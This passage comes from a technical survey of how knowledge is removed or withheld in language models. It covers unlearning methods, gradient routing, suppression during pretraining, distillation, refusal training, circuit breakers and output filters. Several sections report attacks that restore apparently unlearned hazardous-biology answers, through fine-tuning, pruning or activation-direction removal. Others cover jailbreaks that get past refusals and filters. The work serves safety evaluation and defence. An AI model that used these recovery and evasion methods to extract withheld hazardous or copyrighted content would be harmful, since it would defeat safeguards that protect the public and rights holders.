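A better unlearning method would still guarantee only that the listed records were removed. Liu points out that a newspaper can list its own articles but not every quotation and paraphrase of them. Hazardous biology is even harder to list completely. Exactly unlearning the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set would be equivalent to filtering only those documents out of the training data.

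Most of the savings also disappear when the topic is large. With SISA, 24,453 randomly placed documents would almost certainly affect every shard. In Guo and colleagues' method, the worst-case error from removing a batch grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so a batch of this size would produce about 600 million times the error from one record. Bourtoule and colleagues show that a developer who can predict which records people will want deleted can save work by grouping them. For a hazardous topic, the developer would again have to identify the documents before training.

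### Approximate methods

Most methods for unlearning in language models fine-tune the trained model with a two-part loss. One part makes the model worse on the forget set, and the other keeps it good on the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three well-known methods of this kind.

Gradient difference minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term is the ordinary prediction loss on that set. The minus sign reverses normal training on the forget set, so each update makes the correct next token less probable. Reversing the training without the second term can destroy a great deal of useful knowledge too, which is why the retain set is needed.

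This loss has no natural stopping point. Lee and colleagues applied gradient difference to a small model that knew English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set. The loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to more than 30, whereas guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give about 12.5. A loss of 30 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of around one in ten trillion. The model must detect the correct token in some way to avoid it so consistently.

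Maximum entropy gives the training a definite target:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on forget-set text are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. In the same experiment, the loss on Korean rose to between 11.3 and 12.4, close to the value for random guessing, while the loss on English hardly changed.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It minimises

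L = Σ_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

For each token t, h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀(t) is the activation there before unlearning. The vector u points in a random direction, and c sets its length. On forget-set text, training pushes the activations towards c·u, so the later layers receive something close to noise. On retain-set text, it keeps the activations close to h₀(t). α sets the balance between these two goals. The loss depends only on activations, but the model's output changes too because the later layers can no longer use what they receive.

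The best-known example is a public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by only one point. When asked about hazardous biology, the model tends to produce gibberish.

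These methods can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Li and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of different people, brands or concepts can overlap even when the subjects seem unrelated. Unlearning one of them then makes the model worse on the others. They showed that someone could therefore use legitimate deletion requests to damage the model's knowledge of something else. The deletion would still pass the usual check, which covers only the items named in the request.

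None of the three losses trains a model to behave as an oracle model would. A model that had never seen Korean would not give every token the same probability, and one trained without hazardous papers would probably write fluent, mistaken answers instead of gibberish. Copying the oracle's behaviour might seem to solve the problem.

### A model that matched the oracle and still relearned quickly

Lee and colleagues tested this directly, at a scale small enough to train a real oracle. Their first original model had 100 million parameters and trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English half.

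They then trained the original model further, on both English and Korean text, to match the oracle's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The difference fell almost to zero. By this measure, the model had unlearned Korean about as well as is possible with any method based on outputs.

As a control, they trained a third model of the same design, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way. It also came to match the oracle almost perfectly, but it had never contained any knowledge of Korean.

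Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean text for 500 updates, using about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the original model had seen in pretraining. They repeated the test at ten learning rates, which set the size of each update, and used the best result at each stage, as a determined attacker would. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it at every learning rate. The model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

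A second experiment used arithmetic and models with 300 million parameters. The original model was trained on all four operations, while the oracle was trained only on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. As in the first experiment, after copying the oracle, the original model relearned the missing skills much faster than either the oracle or the randomly initialised copy learned them.

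The control rules out the possibility that copying an oracle makes any model quick to learn. The two copies had the same teacher and training data, and differed only in their starting weights. Something left over from the original training must therefore have helped the first copy relearn. Lee and colleagues later based a removal method on the slow relearning of copies with fresh starting weights.

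Two models can give identical outputs but respond very differently to fine-tuning. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b × input. If a is zero, the output is zero for every input, whatever b is. Fine-tuning changes a in proportion to b, and that change is multiplied by b again in the output. With b = 5, the first update therefore changes the output 2,500 times as much as with b = 0.1. No test of the outputs before fine-tuning could have distinguished the two models.

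Two models that produce the same outputs therefore may not contain the same knowledge. The definitions used for SISA and certified removal avoid this problem because they compare the distributions of the models' weights.

The experiments leave some uncertainty about larger models. Korean made up half of the first model's training data, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny part of a normal dataset, and a model might retain less of something it saw less often. The copies matched the oracle on ordinary English, Korean and arithmetic text, but might have differed from it on more unusual inputs. The relearning data contained the skill being tested, so the result concerns how quickly the models learned and doesn't show that particular facts were still stored in the weights.

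### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation, based on activations, for why fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. When Llama 3.1 8B processed text from the forget set (the material to be unlearned), a few directions accounted for most of the variation in its activations. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions. Fine-tuning the model to restore the knowledge often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along other directions.

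In a simplified mathematical model of training, they derive that the share of a change reversed after T updates is about

1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction and k is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second. Unlearning therefore tends to make the changes that later training can undo most quickly.

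Xiao and colleagues also used a relearning test that distinguishes recalling facts from learning them. They divided the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible, and unlearned both. They then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6% and the RMU model 28.7%. After fine-tuning, the RMU model scored 54.6% on questions whose answers it had not been shown. On biology, the RMU model's score rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

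This is better evidence that knowledge remained than if the model had quickly relearned the same material. Some of the increase could still come from the model regaining general skill at multiple-choice questions. Methods that target the less variable directions did better, and the best of them ended at 31.6% on cybersecurity.

### Tests that wrongly certify removal

The simplest check is to ask the model about the unwanted subject. Łucki and colleagues made this stricter by looking at the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, so that a refusal or gibberish would not hide a correct choice. They tested RMU alongside NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less probable than they were originally. For comparison, they also trained a version of the same model to refuse questions about the topic. The accuracies on WMDP's biology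 questions were:

| Test (% correct) | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Specially optimised text before the question | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

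All three protected models score little better than chance on ordinary questions. Reading answers from intermediate layers reveals that the refusal-trained model still has much of the knowledge, but it reveals little in the RMU model. An auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge. The last test restored the RMU model's full original score without changing any weights.

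The other figures need more caution because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, as O'Brien and colleagues showed. Unlearning had evidently disrupted even that shortcut, so a model that recovers to around 46% may have regained only test-taking strategies like this one. All of the recovered scores for NPO are around 46% or lower. The table is therefore strong evidence that RMU left the knowledge in place, but not that NPO did.

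A test can also miss differences if it examines too little of the output. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) studied image classifiers from which developers had removed a whole class, such as cats. Earlier tests checked mainly that the model no longer gave the class any probability. But a classifier never trained on cats should often misclassify them as the most similar remaining class, such as dogs. Existing unlearning methods did not reproduce these mistakes, so a test that examined the probabilities of similar classes could detect the unlearning. Similarly, Che and colleagues found that a loss-based check of a language model can miss a secret that a different prompt still recovers.

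Researchers can compare unlearned models directly with retrained ones when the models are small. Liu describes a 2023 competition in which each entry had to produce 512 unlearned image classifiers, which the organisers compared with 512 classifiers retrained without the forget set, the data to be unlearned. Retrained models scored about 0.19 on the competition's measure. The winner scored about 0.12, and reversing the training on the forget set scored about 0.06. Even with very small networks, the winner's models were clearly distinguishable from retrained ones. Researchers are unlikely to run such a test on a large language model, because they would have to retrain it hundreds of times.

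Inspecting the weights also cannot prove whether a developer left a record out of training, because different datasets can produce the same model. For example, if three or more points lie on a line, deleting one does not change the line that fits them. An auditor would have to check the training process itself.

### What recovery through activations shows

If a method restores the missing answers, they may come from the unlearned model or from the recovery method itself. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, show how easy it is to confuse the two. They took three versions of Zephyr-7B, each unlearned with a different method (RMU, ELM or SimNPO). While each model processed a question, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, then let the unlearned model's remaining layers produce the answer.

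Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned close to the original 65%, rising from about 30% to as much as 66% for the RMU model, from 24% to 63% for ELM, and from 46% to 65% for SimNPO. This might suggest that all the knowledge was still in the models.

Sharma and Trivedi then changed the experiment so that the original and unlearned models saw the answer options in different orders. An unlearned model that worked out the answer itself should choose the letter that was correct in its own version. The RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version about 61% to 64% of the time, and the correct letter in its own version only about 12% of the time. The other two unlearned models behaved the same way. The copied activations were carrying over an answer that the original model had already worked out.

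The experiment shows that the later layers of an unlearned model can still use the original model's activations, but it cannot show that the unlearned model kept the facts. When the researchers copied activations only for the last few tokens of the question, and the RMU and ELM models processed the rest, accuracy stayed at the unlearned models' level.

They then looked for knowledge without using the original model, by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer letter from each model's own activations. The probes were right 67% of the time for the original model, 53% for SimNPO, 33% for RMU and 32% for ELM, where chance is 25%. By this test, RMU and ELM had hidden or removed most of the knowledge, and SimNPO much less.

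In another test, Sharma and Trivedi calculated the difference between each unlearned model's average activation on hazardous biology and its average on general questions, then removed that difference at one layer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49% for RMU and from 24% to 39% for ELM, with no loss on general questions. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. They conclude that the models partly retained the knowledge. That is plausible, but a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, which is not far from these scores, so some of the improvement may again come from recovered test-taking skill.

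Łucki and colleagues' result for RMU is harder to attribute to knowledge supplied by the original model. They used that model to find the directions to remove, but they removed the same directions for every question. A fixed change like this can stop the model from scrambling its activations, but it can carry little of the information needed to answer more than a thousand separate questions. The recovery to 64.7% therefore probably drew on facts that were still in the weights. This fits how the public RMU model was made, since the unlearning changed only three of its layers.

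A useful control would apply each recovery method to a model that never learned the material, such as one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. If that model's score rises as much as the unlearned model's, the method is supplying the answers or helping the model guess.

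## Building removal into training

In the copying experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model whose outputs matched the oracle's still relearned Korean quickly. If a model keeps a trace of what it has learned, a developer has to act during the original training or move the wanted knowledge into new weights. Researchers have tried confining an unwanted subject to a deletable part of the network, training against the subject throughout pretraining, and copying an unlearned model into fresh or damaged weights. The evidence for these methods is experimental, and none comes with a proof about what remains in the finished model.

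### Confining a subject to part of the network

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. In ordinary training, any text can change the weights of all of them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that lets a developer choose which weights a piece of text can change. The developer reserves some neurons for an unwanted subject, directs what the model learns from that subject into them, and deletes those neurons after training.

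Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in every layer. The developer sorts the training text into three classes, which the program treats differently:

| Class of text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
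| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text labelled as unwanted, the program sets the gradients to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. For text labelled as safe, it sets the reserved weights themselves to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text that the classifier is unsure about is treated as unlabelled and trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

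Cloud and colleagues' original version blocks gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. This disrupts the training of other weights and still lets unwanted text change some of the weights the developer keeps. When Shilov and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through training.

### Why unlabelled text drifts into the reserved part

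Masking is more complex than filtering out the labelled text, but it also affects unwanted text that the labels miss. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Suppose the unwanted subject is Spanish. Training on the labelled stories first builds up knowledge of Spanish in the reserved part. When an unlabelled Spanish story arrives, the reserved part is active and already predicts much of it correctly. The remaining error is small, so training does little to build the same knowledge elsewhere.

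Cloud and colleagues saw this effect with very narrow labels. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss on ordinary web text even more than on biology papers. They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and retrained it on two biology papers. Its loss on other biology papers was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the neurons had absorbed knowledge beyond those tokens.

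Absorption seems to require the reserved part to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design called DEMix, in which labelled unwanted text goes through one module, all other text goes through another, and the two never run together. The module the developer keeps therefore learns any unlabelled unwanted text. Deleting the other module removed nothing unless the labels covered all the unwanted text.

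Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave a trained model new stories in English and Spanish, without any masking, and measured the size of the update each story would make to different weights. Updates from the Spanish stories were mainly to the reserved weights, as expected, but updates to the other weights were nearly the same size for both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Absorption has good experimental support, but its mechanism is only partly understood.

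Unlabelled text is also why masking has no formal guarantee. Suppose the developer labelled every document as either unwanted or safe. Unwanted text would change only the reserved weights, and safe text would train the others with the reserved weights set to zero. If the two classes shared no other parameters, such as the numbers that represent each token, the labelled unwanted text could not affect the weights that the developer keeps. Masking would then be equivalent to filtering, with the same guarantee for labelled text and the same weakness for unwanted text that the labels miss. Unlabelled text, however, runs through the whole network, so the reserved weights influence how the others change, which makes absorption possible but removes the guarantee.

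### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested masking on the bilingual children's stories from their filtering experiment, using a 64-million-parameter model and 1.2 billion tokens of text. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter would have. It also made the model's English slightly worse, about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training on data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out.

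They also measured how much the remaining weights had learned from the unlabelled Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a "leakage" of about 0.007, as if the model had learned from only one unlabelled token in 150. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

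For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every level, even though a larger share of their neurons was reserved. Every model had the same number of reserved neurons, which made up an eighth of the neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make the model give Spanish words extremely small probabilities, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by fitting a small adjustment to the model's score for each token, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. The trend covers only very small models.

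### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues next trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned topics to the articles, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers put 10% of the non-biology text in the safe class and left the rest unlabelled.

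They expressed the results as lost compute. A loss of 38%, for example, means a model trained on all of Wikipedia could have reached the same performance with 38% less compute. A negative figure means the method improved performance.

| Subject | Masking | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
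| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than the stricter filter did, while keeping more of the related subjects. Removing articles on military topics instead of biology gave a similar pattern.

Shilov and colleagues report masking's penalty to general knowledge as 6% in their main results and 5% in their detailed breakdown, both relative to an unprotected model. The filtered models did better than the unprotected one because they were trained on more general text with the same compute. Relative to the filtered models, masking's penalty was about 14% to 17%. The 6% figure also leaves out the much larger loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

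A developer might want to keep the full model for trusted users and delete the reserved part only in the public version. This would work badly with the standard settings, because even before deletion the model was so weak at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. Its biology was weak because so few weights could learn from the labelled biology articles. Looser settings reduced this compute loss to 30% before deletion, but the loss after deletion was then only 88%, so the public version would have been better at biology than under the standard settings.

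### Larger models with several removable subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested gradient routing in models of up to five billion parameters. They added a separate module of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module and, in the main experiments, updated the shared part of the network half the time. During training on general text, they sometimes switched on a module at random so that the shared part learned to work with or without it.

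One training run can therefore produce 16 versions of a model, one for each combination of modules. In a model with 800 million parameters, five of these versions performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. In models from 50 million to five billion parameters, the version that kept only virology performed much like a model trained on filtered data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects also grew with model size, which is encouraging for both methods.

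Roland and colleagues then removed half of the labels. On the subjects they wanted to remove, the modular model performed as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training. The filtered model matched one that had completed 85%. These percentages don't measure how much specialised knowledge each model kept, because ordinary English already helps a model predict a virology paper. Still, absorption clearly helped and was clearly incomplete.

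The test with missing labels used only the 800-million-parameter model. The larger runs assumed correct labels, and there was just one run at each of the two largest sizes, so the results do not show whether absorption improves with scale. With complete labels, the simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject did about as well. Roland and colleagues also did not test whether post-training would weaken the separation between the modules.

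Gradient routing has worked in larger models, but for a different purpose. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using it during fine-tuning in models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. This does not test whether gradient routing can keep a subject separate throughout pretraining.

### Training against the removed documents

A filter normally discards the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them as negative examples instead. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the unwanted subject, and they trained models of 113 million to about one billion parameters as follows:

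1. A classifier scores every document for medical content. The developer removes the highest-scoring documents until they make up 20% of all tokens.
2. The most medical of these documents, which make up 5% of all tokens, become the suppression set.
3. The model trains normally on the remaining 80% of the text.
4. After every 50 ordinary updates, starting at the beginning of training, the program takes one step that raises the loss on a batch from the suppression set. The learning rate for this step is five times the ordinary one, or three times for the largest model.

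The extra steps add about 2% to the compute. They also require a third to a half more memory, because the program keeps separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary training and for suppression. These averages set the size and direction of each update. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both in a small model, the model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they kept the averages separate.

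Filtering and suppression need different classifier settings. For filtering, Glarou and Jaggi set the classifier to catch 99% of medical documents, although fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. A mistake in the suppression set is more harmful because the model then trains against useful text, so they used a stricter setting there. With that setting, 94% of the documents in the set were medical, but about half of all medical documents were left out. They did not test how a worse classifier would affect the results.

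Each number below is the change in the largest model's loss per token compared with a model trained on all the text, so higher numbers mean worse predictions.

| Test | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| General exam questions | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Biology exam questions | +0.44 | +1.01 | +0.59 |
| Medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 | +4.09 |

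A rise of 0.59 means the model gave each token of the correct answer, on average, a little over half its former probability, and a rise of 4.09 means it gave about a sixtieth. Filtering caused most of the damage to this model's performance on biology, and suppression added only a little. But in the smallest model, suppression roughly doubled the damage, from 0.49 to 1.01. The loss on general web text hardly changed in either model, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the damage to performance on biology.

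Starting suppression later in training made medical knowledge harder to restore, but could also do more damage to other knowledge. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression raised the loss on biology questions by 0.70 when it began at the start of training, and by 1.02 when it began 60% of the way through and ran for the same number of steps.

Simply raising the loss on unwanted text can badly damage a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that their method avoids this because the ordinary training between suppression steps keeps supporting useful predictions. They tried six alternatives in their smallest model, including maximum entropy, and none gave a better balance between resistance to fine-tuning and general performance.

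A model trained with DETER does not resemble the oracle. At 521 million parameters, DETER raised the loss on medical papers by 11.1, compared with 0.23 for filtering alone. The correct tokens became about 66,000 times less likely, which is almost certainly worse than guessing at random. As with gradient difference, the model must still recognise the right words to avoid them. Even so, the largest model needed about 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to recover as a filtered one, although every model eventually recovered. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting and size, so they could not measure how much these results vary between pretraining runs.

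Suppression also lacks the formal guarantee that filtering provides, because the suppressed documents affect all the weights. This could matter if the documents contain private information. For example, an unusually low probability for someone's phone number might reveal that the number was in the suppression set.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Unlike the other methods, distillation can start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. A "student" model trains to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities for each next token. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues found that if the teacher first goes through unlearning, a student with random starting weights mostly learns the wanted abilities without the unwanted ones.

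They tested this on the same tasks as their oracle experiment, removing Korean from one model and multiplication and division from another. Half of the distillation text was Korean, but the teacher had undergone maximum-entropy unlearning, so its predictions gave the student almost no information about which Korean word should come next.

Starting from random weights requires a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a version called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

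θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_teacher + α·β·N

Here θ_teacher is the teacher's weights after unlearning, and N is random noise like that normally used to initialize a new model. α sets how much of the teacher to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. If both are 1, the student starts from random weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a small amount of noise. The student then learns from the teacher until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once. In tests, α had a much larger effect than β on both robustness and the compute required.

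In the relearning test used in the oracle experiment, students that started from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result came from using RMU to remove multiplication and division. That teacher was already poor, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the maximum-entropy teacher. The quality of the student therefore depends on how well the unlearning worked.

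For UNDO, Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned teacher and 1 is the oracle. In the Korean experiments, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of distillation. At the strongest setting, they report that UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining, and with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Few labels are needed because only the unlearning step uses them. The method still assumes that the labeled examples represent the whole unwanted subject, since the student can copy any ability the teacher still shows.

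Lee and colleagues counted training steps, but the saving in compute is probably smaller because each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds about a third to the compute for each step. With batches of equal size, 80% of the steps would then take slightly more compute than full retraining, and 60% would take about 80% as much. UNDO can also stop while the student is still up to 5% worse than its teacher.

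These experiments used models of 100 and 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. It made the unlearned models harder to retrain, but its balance between robustness and general ability was not clearly better than that of rival methods. With α = 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the smaller models, it recovered only to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

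Lee and colleagues think they had too little data to repair the larger model. They used 300 million tokens, whereas Google had trained the original on two trillion. At α = 0.6, the Korean experiment had needed about 35% of the original training data. The same share for Gemma 2 2B would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A company with the original training data could train on that much, especially if it already planned to distil the model, but nobody seems to have published a test at that scale.

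## Training a model to withhold what it knows

Developers of chat assistants routinely leave knowledge in the weights, train the model not to output it, and often add filters that check what the model writes. This takes much less computation than confining a subject to part of a network or copying a model into new weights, which require changing pretraining or repeating much of it. Copyrighted books are the best test of how well this works, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original word by word.

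### Refusal training

Refusal training usually starts with the developer collecting requests that the model should decline and pairing each with a polite refusal. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The training data also needs to include harmless requests that look similar, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions a virus or a novel.

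Preference training comes next. People, or another model following written rules, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. It sets the scores so that the predicted chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores two points higher than the other answer, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the model toward the same goal without a separate reward model.

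The penalty stops the model from sacrificing good writing for a high score. It also means that this training never removes an answer completely. If p₀(y) is the earlier probability of an answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

If a model is equally likely to recite a page of a novel or to refuse, and the refusal scores one point higher, training with β = 0.1 makes the refusal about 22,000 times as likely as the recitation. But training multiplies the model's original odds by that factor, and those odds depend on the prompt. On a prompt where recitation was originally a million times as likely as refusal, it would still be about 45 times as likely after training.

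Experiments suggest that training a model to refuse makes a fairly small change inside it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each one a single direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where a refusal would begin.

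Changes like these are unlikely to erase facts. In the comparison by Łucki and colleagues, the model trained to refuse scored close to chance on biology questions, but answers read from its intermediate layers were still right 48% of the time.

### Circuit breaking

A refusal depends on the model recognising a bad request. Circuit breaking is meant to work even when it doesn't, by disrupting the model's activations once it starts to produce harmful text. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The training data contains harmful requests along with harmful answers, plus ordinary conversations as a retain set. The method minimises

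L = a · Σ_harmful max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t))) + b · Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖

As in the formula for RMU, h(t) and h₀(t) are a token's activations now and before this training. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction until they are at right angles to it. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. As training goes on, a and b shift the balance from the first term towards the second.

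Circuit breaking changes a model's activations so that later layers cannot use them, and the model may begin a harmful answer and trail off into nonsense. RMU does much the same by pushing activations towards a random direction. Researchers describe RMU as unlearning and circuit breaking as a safeguard, but the labels mostly reflect different claims about the result. Both methods mainly disrupt access to knowledge, and later fine-tuning can restore that access.

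### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it. The simplest kind looks for long matches with an index of protected works. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, describe what seems to be such a filter in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several well-known books, the service often returned an empty answer with a notice that named the book and gave the position of the match. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books in its serving system, though a filter could also work from hashes, short codes computed from each passage.

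A filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a copy with a few words changed. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues used a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data, but the model still produced close copies, sometimes in response to ordinary prompts.

Other filters classify text by its meaning. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by about 24% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

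### The case for withholding

All these methods take little compute compared with pretraining. A developer can try new refusal examples without touching the pretraining data, and can update a filter without retraining the main model. This helps when the rules change. If a publisher licenses a novel to an AI company, the company can take it off the filter's list the same day, whereas a company that had left the novel out of pretraining would have to train the model on it first.

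Withholding can also depend on context, which is hard to achieve by changing the weights. *1984* is still in copyright in the United States but no longer in Britain, so a company could let a British user read a chapter and refuse an American. It could allow a short quotation in a review and block a whole chapter. It could also give a vetted vaccine laboratory answers about hazardous biology that it withholds from everyone else. The model keeps its full knowledge for related tasks, while filtering and unlearning usually weaken its knowledge of neighbouring subjects at least a little.

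Most of these safeguards require the company to run the model itself. When a company publishes the weights, its filters are not included, and the model's trained refusals apply equally to every user until someone removes them.

### Why passing a test sets no limit

If a developer tries 10,000 prompts drawn at random from some source and the model withholds the protected text every time, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from that source would extract the text. This bound doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately. They need only one that works, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^250 different prompts of 50 tokens.

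A low failure rate also offers little protection when people can easily make thousands of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is more than 99%. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of production models, GPT-4.1 refused thousands of attempts to extract the first *Harry Potter* book before it continued the text.

Defences can hold up much better against automated attacks than against human testers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) had people attack several protected models, including one with circuit breaking. They succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the reported success rates of automated attacks against such defences were below 10%.

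Better filters may not close this gap entirely. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on specially constructed cases, so it does not show that today's filters must fail, but it does rule out a general proof that every model has an efficient filter that works. VaultGemma's guarantee, by contrast, covers prompts that nobody has tried, because it follows from how Google trained the model.

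### Books recovered from production models

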